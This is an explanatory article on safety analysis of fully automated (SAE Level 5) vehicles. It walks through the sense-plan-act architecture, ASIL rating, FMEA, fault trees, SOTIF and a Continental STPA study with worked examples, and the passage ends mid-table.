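# Safety Analysis of Sensing, Planning and Actuation in Fully Automated Vehicles (SAE Level 5)

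## What do sense, plan and act mean in a Level 5 vehicle?

A fully automated vehicle can drive itself on the road wherever a human could reasonably drive, and needs nobody to take over when something goes wrong. Engineers commonly divide its work into three linked functions. It senses its surroundings, plans what to do, and acts through steering, brakes and drive. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this scheme, which predates self-driving cars, to robotics, where researchers long held that an autonomous robot's control system should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. The scheme helps safety analysts identify where to look for failures, since each function can fail in its own way, as can each transfer of data between functions.

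### The driving task, the levels and the design domain

The vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industries. Its document J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), has new short descriptions of the levels. The table paraphrases these beside the older names.

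| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | Description in the 2026 edition, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does all the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system supports steering or speed, and the driver supervises continually |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system supports steering and speed, and the driver supervises continually |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions, and a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
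| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions and needs no human driving to mitigate risk |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives under all conditions in which humans can drive and needs no human driving |

SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the formal definitions, and that the document is not a safety standard. A level describes the role that designers intend for the system, not how well the system performs it. A vehicle designed to drive on every road in the country without human help could therefore be Level 5 even if it drove badly. The level also depends on which feature is engaged, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 4 on the next.

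What the system automates is the "dynamic driving task". The previous edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines this as all the real-time functions that it takes to operate a vehicle in traffic, and lists six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
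4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals.

SAE classifies choosing the destination and waypoints as strategic functions, which are outside the driving task. Serban and colleagues point out that a Level 5 vehicle has to perform them anyway, because the user may do nothing more than type in an address.

Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 relies on a human fallback. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. At both Level 4 and Level 5, the ADS must be able to deal with its own failures and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue the trip. SAE gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle in a city centre that has a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and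 summons help.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in their operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives freeway traffic jams as one possible domain and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as another. A Level 4 system is limited to such a domain, wide or narrow, while a Level 5 system is designed to drive in any conditions a human driver could manage. A whiteout that would stop a competent human driver may also stop a Level 5 vehicle.

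The 2026 wording also suggests a difference between Levels 4 and 5, because it describes human driving as unnecessary "to mitigate risk" at Level 4 but as unnecessary without qualification at Level 5. A Level 4 vehicle at the edge of its domain can stop safely and still leave its passengers short of their destination unless one of them drives.

A Level 4 developer who finds that a sensor performs poorly in heavy snow can exclude heavy snow from the design domain. Because Level 5 allows no such exclusion, its developers have to make the vehicle cope with any snow that people drive in.

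No Level 5 vehicle is in service. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4. Božović's August 2026 Engadget explainer, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to…*, treats Level 5 as a goal that is still hard to achieve. Evidence from the road therefore comes from Level 4 and test vehicles, while the Level 5 architectures that engineers have analysed are designs.

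### The blocks and the data between them

Engineers at the German automotive company Continental drew one such design and used it as the basis for a hazard analysis with the University of Stuttgart. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq (2016), in *A systematic approach based on STPA for developing a dependable architecture*, presented it block by block at a conference in Zürich. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, then described it in prose. (STPA is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control and not only of components.)

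The sense group starts with cameras, short- and long-range radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and wheel-speed sensors. Continental's engineers also count the high-definition map and the backend, a remote server that exchanges data with the vehicle, as sensors. This is sensible for a safety analysis because an outdated map, like a dirty lens, can give the planner wrong information. Software interprets the raw readings as objects, data fusion combines data from the different sensors, and localisation works out where the vehicle is.

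The system stores the results in two models. The environment model describes the outside world, and Lammering and Abdulkhaleq list its contents as road data, dynamic objects, a grid, a map and the situation. In this field, a grid usually means the ground divided into small cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown. The vehicle model describes the car itself, which engineers call the "ego" vehicle, and contains its pose (position and heading), dynamics and localisation.

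Planning moves from general to specific decisions. The driving strategy chooses manoeuvres, such as following, yielding or changing lane. Trajectory planning turns the chosen manoeuvre into a precise path through space and time that avoids collisions. Motion control, which contains a lateral and a longitudinal controller, turns that path into requests to the actuators. The act group consists of the steering system, the brake system and the engine or other drive, and the drawing leaves space for more actuators.

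| From | To | What crosses the link |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, map and backend | Data fusion and localisation | Interpreted readings, reduced to objects; map and backend data |
| Data fusion and localisation | Environment model and vehicle model | Combined objects and road features; the vehicle's own position and motion |
| Environment model and vehicle model | Driving strategy and trajectory planning | Road, objects, grid, map and situation; ego pose and dynamics |
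| Driving strategy | Trajectory planning | The manoeuvre to perform |
| Trajectory planning | Motion control | The trajectory |
| Motion control | Steering, brakes and drive | Torque requests |
| The moving vehicle and its surroundings | Sensors | New measurements, which close the loop |

The planning functions exchange more data with each other than the table shows. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq also name an object-prediction function, and they list intentions, predicted trajectories and dynamic predictions among the data. To choose a safe path, a planner must know where other road users are likely to be in two seconds as well as where they are now.

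The trajectory deserves a closer look, because it is the single product of everything upstream of motion control. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues define it as a time sequence of points, each with nine fields:

- a timestamp;
- the x position;
- the y position;
- velocity, v;
- acceleration, a, the rate at which velocity changes;
- track angle, the direction of travel;
- jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt;
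- curvature, κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn;
- curvature rate, which describes how quickly the bend tightens or opens and so how fast the steering has to move.

A trajectory's fields constrain one another. Velocity has to match the change in position from one timestamp to the next, and acceleration has to match the change in velocity. Speed v and curvature κ together determine the sideways acceleration, v²κ. At 14 metres per second on a bend with a 50-metre radius, that is 14² × 0.02, or about 3.9 metres per second squared, which is hard cornering on a dry road and may be too much on a wet one. A motion controller could in principle use these relations to reject a garbled trajectory, but not to detect a dangerous one, because a mathematically consistent trajectory can still run through a pedestrian who is missing from the environment model.

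### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose that a Level 5 car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. (The case and its figures are invented for illustration.)

Until that moment, the environment model contains the van as an object and the strip of ground behind it as unknown cells. Then a camera records part of a human outline, and the lidar returns a few points from a place that had none before. Interpretation software turns the outline and the points into separate candidate objects. Data fusion matches these and merges them into one pedestrian, with a position, a velocity and a measure of confidence. Localisation allows the environment model to hold the pedestrian, the van, the kerb and the lane in one frame of reference.

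Object prediction projects the pedestrian's path forward and finds that it crosses the car's lane. The driving strategy switches from "follow the lane" to "stop". Trajectory planning computes a new series of points that keep the car in its lane, with curvature near zero and velocity falling to zero before the crossing point. It checks this trajectory for collisions, including with anything in the next lane if the plan involves a swerve. The longitudinal controller converts the falling velocity into requests for zero drive torque and high braking torque, which the brakes apply while the lateral controller keeps the car straight.

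Feedback now runs on two timescales. In the faster loop, wheel-speed sensors measure how fast the car is slowing, and motion control compares the measurement with the trajectory. If the car is slowing less than planned, the controller increases the braking, up to the limit of the tyres' grip. The slower loop responds to changes in the street. The cameras and lidar record the pedestrian again, who is now closer and may have frozen in the road or started running, and the system updates the environment model, the prediction and the trajectory.

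Each block on this route takes time, and the delays add up. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. If it starts braking half a second after the pedestrian appears, it travels another 7 metres before it slows and stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian. With a full second of delay, it travels 14 metres before it slows and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. This can happen even if every block returns the right answer, because each may return it slightly late.

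### Functions, boxes and disputed boundaries

The blocks are functions and don't correspond to separate physical parts. Carmakers spread software over many small embedded computers, called electronic control units, and a single function may need several of them. SAE also notes that a driving automation system may use the same processing module or code as other systems in the vehicle. Two blocks that are separate in the diagram can therefore run on one processor and both stop if it fails, which is a common-cause failure. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq, engineers at Continental, dealt with this by working in levels. They put the whole vehicle at the top, systems such as driving strategy and trajectory planning beneath it, and software and hardware components only at the third level. An end-to-end model, which is trained as a whole to map sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands, merges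 several of the functions themselves.

Authors also disagree on where one group ends and the next begins. Motion control is the most awkward case. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues list it under planning. A research group at the Technical University of Braunschweig counts trajectory following as part of actuation. Serban and colleagues put vehicle control in a class of its own, between the two. Even the Continental paper draws the line in more than one place, since the "function platform" it sets out to analyse issues the trajectory, while motion control receives it from outside the platform. SAE groups the subtasks differently again, placing detection of the vehicle's position relative to the lane boundaries, which looks like sensing, under lateral motion control.

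Whether the controller belongs to planning or actuation is a matter of convention, but the choice affects how failures are classified. If a car receives a good trajectory but follows it badly, drifting wide on a bend, that counts as a planning failure on Continental's drawing and an actuation failure on the Braunschweig drawing. Anyone comparing counts of "planning failures" from two studies should first check which drawing each study used. The larger risk is that the planning and actuator teams may each assume the other has analysed the controller.

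Serban and colleagues offer a useful comparison with Continental because they derived their architecture from SAE's list of subtasks. It has seven classes of components in sequence: sensor abstractions, sensor fusion, world model, behaviour generation, planning, vehicle control and actuator interfaces. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in Continental's architecture. The world model corresponds to the environment and vehicle models, and behaviour generation resembles the driving strategy, with route-finding added. Their trajectory contains less information than Continental's, however. In their lane-change example, it gives the desired position and orientation, and vehicle control calculates the acceleration, steering and braking. They also include a component for signalling the car's intentions to others, which covers SAE's sixth subtask, while Continental's drawing names no actuator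 for lights or horn.

Their design includes an alert that hands control to a trained driver when the system cannot fulfil its goal, and they say that vehicles up to and including Level 4 need it. The alert has no purpose at Level 5, and the claim about Level 4 fits poorly with SAE's definitions, under which a Level 4 system may let a human take over but cannot depend on one for safety.

The bigger difference is in the overall structure. Serban and colleagues object to a pure sense-plan-act chain because building a detailed internal picture takes time, so in fast-changing surroundings a plan may be out of date before the vehicle carries it out. They therefore send sensor data along two paths, one through the world model and the planner, and a shorter one that does only simple processing and goes almost directly to the actuators. They also add a separate group of safety functions that watches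 for malfunctions and can trigger emergency braking. In the pedestrian example, the short path could apply the brakes while the planner was still working.

The emergency function adds a new link to analyse. The brakes may receive commands from it and from the longitudinal controller at the same time, so something has to determine which takes precedence. Serban and colleagues propose that each message carry a priority flag, and leave the details to the manufacturer.

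## What does each kind of safety analysis look for?

A vehicle can run into a stopped lorry because its camera has broken down, or because a working camera cannot distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addresses these two causes in separate standards. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault.

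### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the system depart from it, while ISO 21448 addresses insufficiencies in the function itself. The faults include random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out, and systematic failures, such as a programming error in every car of a series. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could also be called a systematic fault, since a poor specification is also a human mistake made during development, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. Self-diagnosis and a backup address a radar breakdown, whereas too short a radar range requires a better radar or a lower speed.

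Both standards cover some causes of harm, including weather and foreseeable misuse. Eye damage from a lidar beam and attacks on the vehicle's software fall outside both and have their own standards. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people, so its definitions omit damage to property, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out.

### Rating a hazard

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the ISO 26262 procedure for deciding how much protection a function needs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) places it early in development, after engineers have defined the "item" (the system under analysis) and before they design its protection. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) used HARA to analyse steering that keeps a car in its lane,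 at automation levels from 1 to 5.

1. The analysts list driving situations. Becker and colleagues combined speed, road type, driver manoeuvres and the presence of pedestrians into 48 scenarios.
2. They identify hazards, the ways in which a malfunction could make the whole vehicle dangerous. One of the hazards in the study was too little steering correction, so that the car leaves its lane.
3. They pair each hazard with a situation, which gives a hazardous event.
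4. They rate each event for severity, exposure and controllability.
5. They look up the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. The hazard receives the strictest level that it earns in any situation.
6. They write a safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the hazard or limit its effects.

The three ratings use these classes:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
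|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

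Exposure rates how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the part fails. For severity, one method in the standard assigns S3 when the chance of critical or worse injuries exceeds 10 per cent.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the highest possible sum of the classes, S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, gives ASIL D. In the rest of the lookup table, a sum of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality processes are enough. An event in class 0 on any scale falls outside the table.

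The example for this and the other methods is a car that does not brake when the car ahead slows. In an illustrative rating for a motorway, the crash could kill (S3), cars spend much of their time there (E4), and no driver can intervene (C3), which gives ASIL D. In a slow city queue, only the severity changes, to S1, which gives ASIL B. The hazard takes the stricter level, D, and the safety goal might be that the vehicle shall brake in time for slower traffic ahead.

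These ratings are less objective than they look. In their Level 5 study, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rated the loss of steering on a highway at S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. Becker and colleagues rated fast driving on a divided highway at E4 because it takes up more than a tenth of operating time. That rating would have raised the Level 5 result to ASIL D, the strictest level. The result therefore depends on a judgement about how much highway driving a future vehicle will do.

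### Controllability without a driver

The controllability rating lowers the required ASIL when a person can still prevent the harm. An event rated S3 and E4 needs only ASIL B if an alert driver can easily correct the problem (C1), but it needs ASIL D if it is rated C3. At Level 5, analysts usually assign C3 to every hazardous event. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues did so because nobody expects the occupant to take control. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5, and chose C3 as the most conservative value because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that ratings will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards.

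With controllability fixed, only severity and exposure still affect the result:

| With C3 throughout | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

Carmakers often build automated vehicles on platforms designed for human drivers. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that the existing parts must then meet stricter requirements than they were designed for, and engineers have to analyse them again. Becker and colleagues give an example of a rating that depends on the driver. An unwanted swerve may get a lower ASIL in an analysis of the brakes than in an analysis of the steering, because a driver whose brakes pull to one side can still steer against the pull. A Level 5 vehicle has no driver to do this, so the lower rating for the brakes no longer holds unless something else can do the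 steering.

But ISO 26262's definition of controllability has never covered only drivers. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as the ability to avoid harm through timely reactions "of the driver". The 2018 edition, as reproduced in *Controllability* (2025) by the EU-funded project FAME, refers to "the persons involved", who can include passengers and people near the vehicle.

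So C3 is a convention for driverless vehicles and does not follow from the definition. If a Level 5 car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may well stop in time, and a pedestrian can step away from a car that creeps forward at walking pace. With the slowing car ahead, though, the people at risk are in front and facing the other way, so C3 is hard to dispute. Because some bystanders are children and none has agreed to be relied on for safety, analysts who want a lower class should have to show, for each event, that bystanders would notice the danger and have time and room to react.

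Shinde and colleagues propose to supplement controllability with two measurable properties. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition before a fault causes harm. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour before they must commit to a response. Transferability has four classes, from T0 for a seamless transfer to T3 for no achievable fallback. They also compare the class that designers claim with the class that tests support in a given scene. For example, designers may claim T0 in a scene where a blocked shoulder means the car can only stop in its lane, which may amount to T2. The gap is then two classes, and the claim is invalid for that scene.

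Predictability fits the standard's wording well, since it concerns people who could avoid the harm. Transferability fits less well, because if the fallback is part of the system under analysis, counting it as controllability would lower the ASIL and so weaken the requirements on that same fallback. Becker and colleagues gave no credit for other vehicle systems that might keep the car safe, because no rule requires manufacturers to install them.

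### From the part to the effect

HARA establishes that failing to brake is serious, but not which part could cause the failure. For that, engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst takes one part or function at a time, lists the ways in which it can fail, and follows each of these "failure modes" to its effect on the vehicle. For the slowing car ahead, part of such an analysis might look like this:

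| Part or function | Failure mode | Effect nearby | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward radar | Sends nothing | Data fusion relies on camera and lidar | Brakes, perhaps later than usual |
| Forward radar | Repeats its last reading | The gap to the car ahead seems constant | May hold its speed |
| Data fusion | Drops the car ahead | The environment model contains an empty lane | Does not brake |
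| Object prediction | Delivers an old forecast | The planner expects the car ahead to keep its speed | Brakes late |
| Trajectory planning | Repeats an old trajectory | Motion control follows a plan without braking | Does not brake |
| Motion control | Requests no braking torque | The brakes stay released | Does not brake |
| Main brakes | Deliver half the requested torque | The car slows less than planned | Needs a longer distance to stop |

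The two radar rows show why analysts list each part's failure modes and not just the parts. Software can easily detect a silent radar and fall back on the other sensors. But a frozen reading looks like good data, so data fusion may estimate that the car ahead is holding its speed. A counter that changes with every message would let the software detect the frozen radar, and the analyst can make that counter a requirement.

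FMEA is thorough about single failures, and engineers can apply it to a part before they know every accident the part might contribute to. It is weak at covering combinations of failures. The table shows that the car can manage without its radar if the camera and lidar work. Engineers would fill in a separate row for the camera on the assumption that the radar works, so neither row would cover both failing at once.

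### From the accident to its causes

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and identifies its possible causes, then the possible causes of each of those, and so on. Logic gates connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues consider the main advantage over FMEA to be that fault trees show interactions, and they hold that a fault tree should contain every failure mode from the FMEA.

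Here is a simplified tree for the same case:

- The car does not brake enough for the slowing car ahead (OR)
  - Sensing: the environment model does not contain the slowing car (OR)
    - Data fusion drops it
    - All three sensors miss it (AND)
      - The radar misses it
      - The camera misses it
      - The lidar misses it
  - Planning: the trajectory contains too little braking (OR)
    - Object prediction delivers an old forecast
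    - Trajectory planning repeats an old trajectory
  - Acting: the wheels receive too little braking torque (OR)
    - Motion control requests none
    - Both brake systems fail (AND)
      - The main brakes fail
      - The backup brakes fail

Even without probabilities, engineers can use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has six. Four contain a single event each (a failure of data fusion, object prediction, trajectory planning or motion control), one contains all three sensor failures, and one contains both brake failures. A designer would start with the four single events because each can cause the crash on its own.

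The picture changes if the three sensors share a power supply. Write *r*, *c* and *l* for the separate failures of radar, camera and lidar, and *w* for a failure of the supply. Each sensor is now lost if it fails itself or if the supply fails, so all three are lost when

(*r* or *w*) and (*c* or *w*) and (*l* or *w*),

which simplifies to

*w* or (*r* and *c* and *l*).

Failure of the shared supply is now a seventh, single-event cut set. This is a common-cause failure, and it appears in the tree only if the analyst knows about the shared supply and includes it.

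The architecture by Serban and colleagues includes a separate emergency-braking function. Adding this function to the tree would put an AND gate above the planning branch, because a planning error would then lead to a crash only if the emergency function also failed. The function would not help if both brake systems failed, and it would help with missed objects only to the extent that it has its own sensors or processing.

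Schönemann and colleagues built a tree of failure events for automated valet parking, a Level 4 function in which the car and the garage's management system share the work. The tree's top branches are sensing, planning and acting, and a failure event in any of them is enough to violate the safety goal. The sensing branch covers three kinds of uncertainty: whether an object exists, what class it belongs to, and its measured state (position, size and speed). The planning branch runs from the choice of mission down to the trajectory. The acting branch covers steering, shifting, accelerating and braking, each of which can fail because of implausible commands or damaged components.

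They then turned branches into requirements, some of them numerical. German rules give a narrowest lane of 2.75 metres and a widest vehicle of 2.50 metres, which leaves 12.5 centimetres on each side. This margin must cover both the car's error about its own position and its error about an object's position, so if the two are equal, neither may exceed 6.25 centimetres. A sensor accurate only to 20 centimetres would violate this requirement even if it worked exactly as its maker promised.

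Abdulkhaleq and colleagues argue that FMEA and fault trees come from reliability theory and cannot deal adequately with software failures, human error or harmful interactions between components that all work. The valet-parking tree shows that an analyst can put an inadequate performance into a fault tree. But the method does little to help the analyst think of one, and in that study the prompt was the three uncertainties, which are not part of the method. So the criticism applies more to how engineers usually use these methods than to what the methods can represent.

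Schönemann and colleagues acknowledge that communication between the vehicle and its surroundings does not fit the fixed three-part division. This omission matters because one of their two ASIL D goals was to protect communication between the car and the garage.

### When nothing has broken

ISO 21448 describes a chain of events that can lead to harm without a fault. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, illustrates this chain with a driverless people mover at a bus stop in Braunschweig. Snow covers the kerbstone, and the vehicle drives over it to the side where people are waiting. The table compares this example with a version of the example in which the car ahead slows.

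| Link in the chain | The snow-covered kerb | The slowing car ahead (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The vehicle does not perceive lanes well enough | The specified following gap takes no account of tyre grip |
| Triggering condition | Snow covers the kerbstone | The car's part-worn tyres meet a wet road |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle drives over the kerb | The car follows too closely for its own braking |
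| Hazard | It does not keep a minimum distance from people | The gap is too short for an emergency stop |
| Scenario condition | People are standing in the bus-stop area | The car ahead, on better tyres, brakes hard |
| Hazardous event | The vehicle gets too close to those people | The car cannot stop in time |
| Harm | A collision injures them | A rear-end collision injures the occupants |

In this chain, a triggering condition activates the insufficiency and so helps to cause the behaviour. A scenario condition turns the resulting hazard into possible harm. If the bus stop is empty, the vehicle still drives over the kerb, but there is nobody to hit. The vehicle could therefore repeat the hazardous behaviour many times on a test drive past empty bus stops without injuring anyone, which is a good reason to count behaviours as well as crashes. In ISO's model, people's inability to control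 the event is also a contributing factor, so controllability matters here too.

The gap to the car in front can be unsafe even when every part of the rear car works correctly. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 30 metres apart, and the rear car starts braking half a second after the one in front. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the front car stops in about 56 metres and the rear car in 71, so a 30-metre gap is enough. If the wet road limits the rear car to 6 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres but has only 86, and it hits the stationary car at about 24 km/h. Its sensors detected everything, its planner followed the specification, and its brakes used all the available grip. ISO's examples of functional insufficiencies include an incomplete specification of following distance.

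ISO divides functional insufficiencies into insufficiencies of specification, such as requirements that omit an uncommon road sign, and performance insufficiencies, such as limited sensor range or computing power. The two can be hard to tell apart. Ahlbrecht and colleagues attribute the bus-stop accident in one place to insufficient perception of lanes, and in another to the designers' failure to provide for covered kerbs. The distinction matters because a performance problem calls for better perception, while a specification problem calls for a new requirement, perhaps to slow down and keep further left when the kerb is not visible.

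The standard has a counterpart to the gates of a fault tree. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, such as a camera, the result is an "output insufficiency". ISO calls the element's insufficiency a single-point functional insufficiency if this result leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. For example, a camera's inability to detect a kerb under snow is single-point in a vehicle that relies on the camera alone, but may be multiple-point if lidar can still register the raised edge.

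To find triggering conditions, Ahlbrecht and colleagues start with the intended behaviour, here to keep the lane and stop where a passenger is waiting, and vary it with keywords. Applying "provided incorrectly" to the manoeuvre gives a vehicle that leaves its lane and mounts the kerb. Applying "not provided" to the validity of the stop gives a vehicle that stops where it should not, and following traffic may run into it. For each behaviour, they then look for at least one insufficiency and at least one trigger. The keywords work well on behaviour that someone has already described, but they cannot produce a situation that nobody has thought of.

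### Sense, plan and act in ISO 21448

The division into three layers is part of the standard itself. Clause 4.2.3 of ISO 21448 presents a sense-plan-act model among the basic principles, and later clauses follow the same lines:

| Activity | Clause | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Finding insufficiencies and triggering conditions | 7.3.2 | Planning algorithms |
| | 7.3.3 | Sensors and actuators |
| Evaluating known scenarios | 10.3 | Sensing |
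| | 10.4 | Planning algorithms |
| | 10.5 | Actuation |
| | 10.6 | The integrated system |

Grouping sensors with actuators makes sense for an analysis of triggers, because physical conditions affect both directly. Snow can hide a kerb from a camera and reduce a tyre's grip. It affects a planning algorithm only through the data the algorithm receives, and the typical triggers for planning are unusual combinations of road users, rules and road layouts. For verification, the standard separates sensing from actuation and adds the integrated system, because layers that each pass their own tests can still work badly together. Data fusion and motion control do not appear in any of these headings, so a company that divides the work by clause has to decide which team takes them.

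Clause 11 addresses unknown hazardous scenarios. It is particularly important at Level 5, because the vehicle has no limited design domain that would exclude unfamiliar conditions.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remain in force in December 2026, but ISO is revising both. Drafts of ISO 26262 Part 5, on hardware, and Part 8, on supporting processes, entered a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The Part 8 draft still excludes the nominal performance of systems, so ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 will probably keep their separate scopes. The working title of ISO 26262 Part 3, which covers HARA, has changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, and its scope still runs from Level 1 to Level 5. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses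 artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

### Which method finds what in each layer

The table compares the methods that search for causes inside the vehicle. HARA has no column because it rates dangerous events for the vehicle as a whole, whichever layer they come from. STPA, the control-based method that Abdulkhaleq and colleagues combined with HARA, starts from the commands and feedback between the layers.

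| Layer | FMEA | Fault tree | ISO 21448 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Finds the effects of a dead or frozen sensor. Misses a working sensor that snow or glare defeats. | Finds which sensors must fail together, and shared causes that the analyst draws in. Misses conditions that nobody put in the tree. | Finds weather, objects and layouts that defeat working sensors. Leaves broken hardware to ISO 26262. |
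| Planning | Finds the effects of missing, old or garbled output. Misses a poor decision by software that meets its specification. | Finds planning errors that lead to the chosen accident. Misses accidents that nobody chose as a top event. | Finds gaps in rules, predictions and assumptions. Misses situations outside the analysts' scenarios. |
| Motion control and actuation | Finds weak, stuck or unrequested steering and braking. Misses combinations of failures. | Finds combinations, such as the loss of main and backup brakes. Often misses small delays that add up. | Finds limits of grip, force and response time. Leaves a broken valve or motor to ISO 26262. |
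| Links between layers | Finds lost or corrupted messages if the analyst lists each link as a part. Misses a correct message that two teams interpret differently. | Finds link failures that have a branch of their own. Misses them if the tree has only sense, plan and act branches. | Finds mismatched assumptions when analysts examine the integrated system. Can miss them when each team studies only its own layer. |

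## What did a hazard analysis of a whole Level 5 architecture find?

Engineers at Continental and researchers at the University of Stuttgart applied STPA to a complete Level 5 design, from its cameras and backend to its steering and brakes. They listed 176 hazards, the largest share in sensing and the environment model, and wrote safety requirements while the design was at an early stage. Some links in their published examples are weak, and they did not run a second method on the same design to see what STPA had missed.

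### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers use FMEA and fault trees mostly to find parts that fail. They use STPA, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in 2004, to find commands that are dangerous in the situation in which a controller gives them. A controller sends commands, or "control actions", to a process and receives feedback from it. It uses the feedback to build a process model, an internal picture of the process's state, and its control algorithm chooses commands based on that model.

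A sound algorithm can choose a disastrous command if its process model is wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft using thrusters to land. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer's process model then wrongly showed the craft on the ground, so the computer disabled the thrusters and the lander crashed. Tutorial slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, describe an accident of this kind in which the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Such accidents can happen without any component failing. In a Level 5 car, the environment model and the vehicle model serve as the process model, and the planner can make the same kind of error if a pedestrian is missing from them.

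Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps:

1. The analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They list losses, which can involve anything that stakeholders value, and hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough.
2. They model the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and processes with the commands and feedback that pass between them.
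3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
4. They build loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why the process might not carry out a safe one.

Along the way, the analysts turn their findings into safety constraints, rules the design must obey. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues use an older numbering that groups the first two steps as Step 0 and calls the others Steps 1 and 2.

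### The Level 5 design as a control problem

The team began with losses, which it called accidents. These included a collision with an object moving ahead on a highway, a crash after the car lost its backend signals, and a collision caused by a wrong driving strategy. The 2016 talk by Lammering and Abdulkhaleq includes a crash after someone has manipulated the sensor data. It also labels each accident with the properties at stake, which include security and availability as well as functional safety and SOTIF, so the analysis covers more than ISO 26262 does.

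The main controller in the control structure is the "function platform", which sends the trajectory to motion control and receives feedback from the sensors. At the top level, which the team called level 0, the platform is a single box. An instruction to change lane passes from the driving strategy to trajectory planning inside that box, so the level 0 analysis does not examine it as a command. The team left the lower levels for later work.

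Abdulkhaleq and colleagues then checked each command for four ways of being unsafe. The table applies these to the trajectory, using the earlier example of a car ahead that slows down. (The entries are illustrations and do not come from the study.)

| Way of being unsafe | The trajectory when the car ahead slows |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The platform sends nothing, and motion control has no new path to follow |
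| Provided incorrectly | The trajectory holds the present speed |
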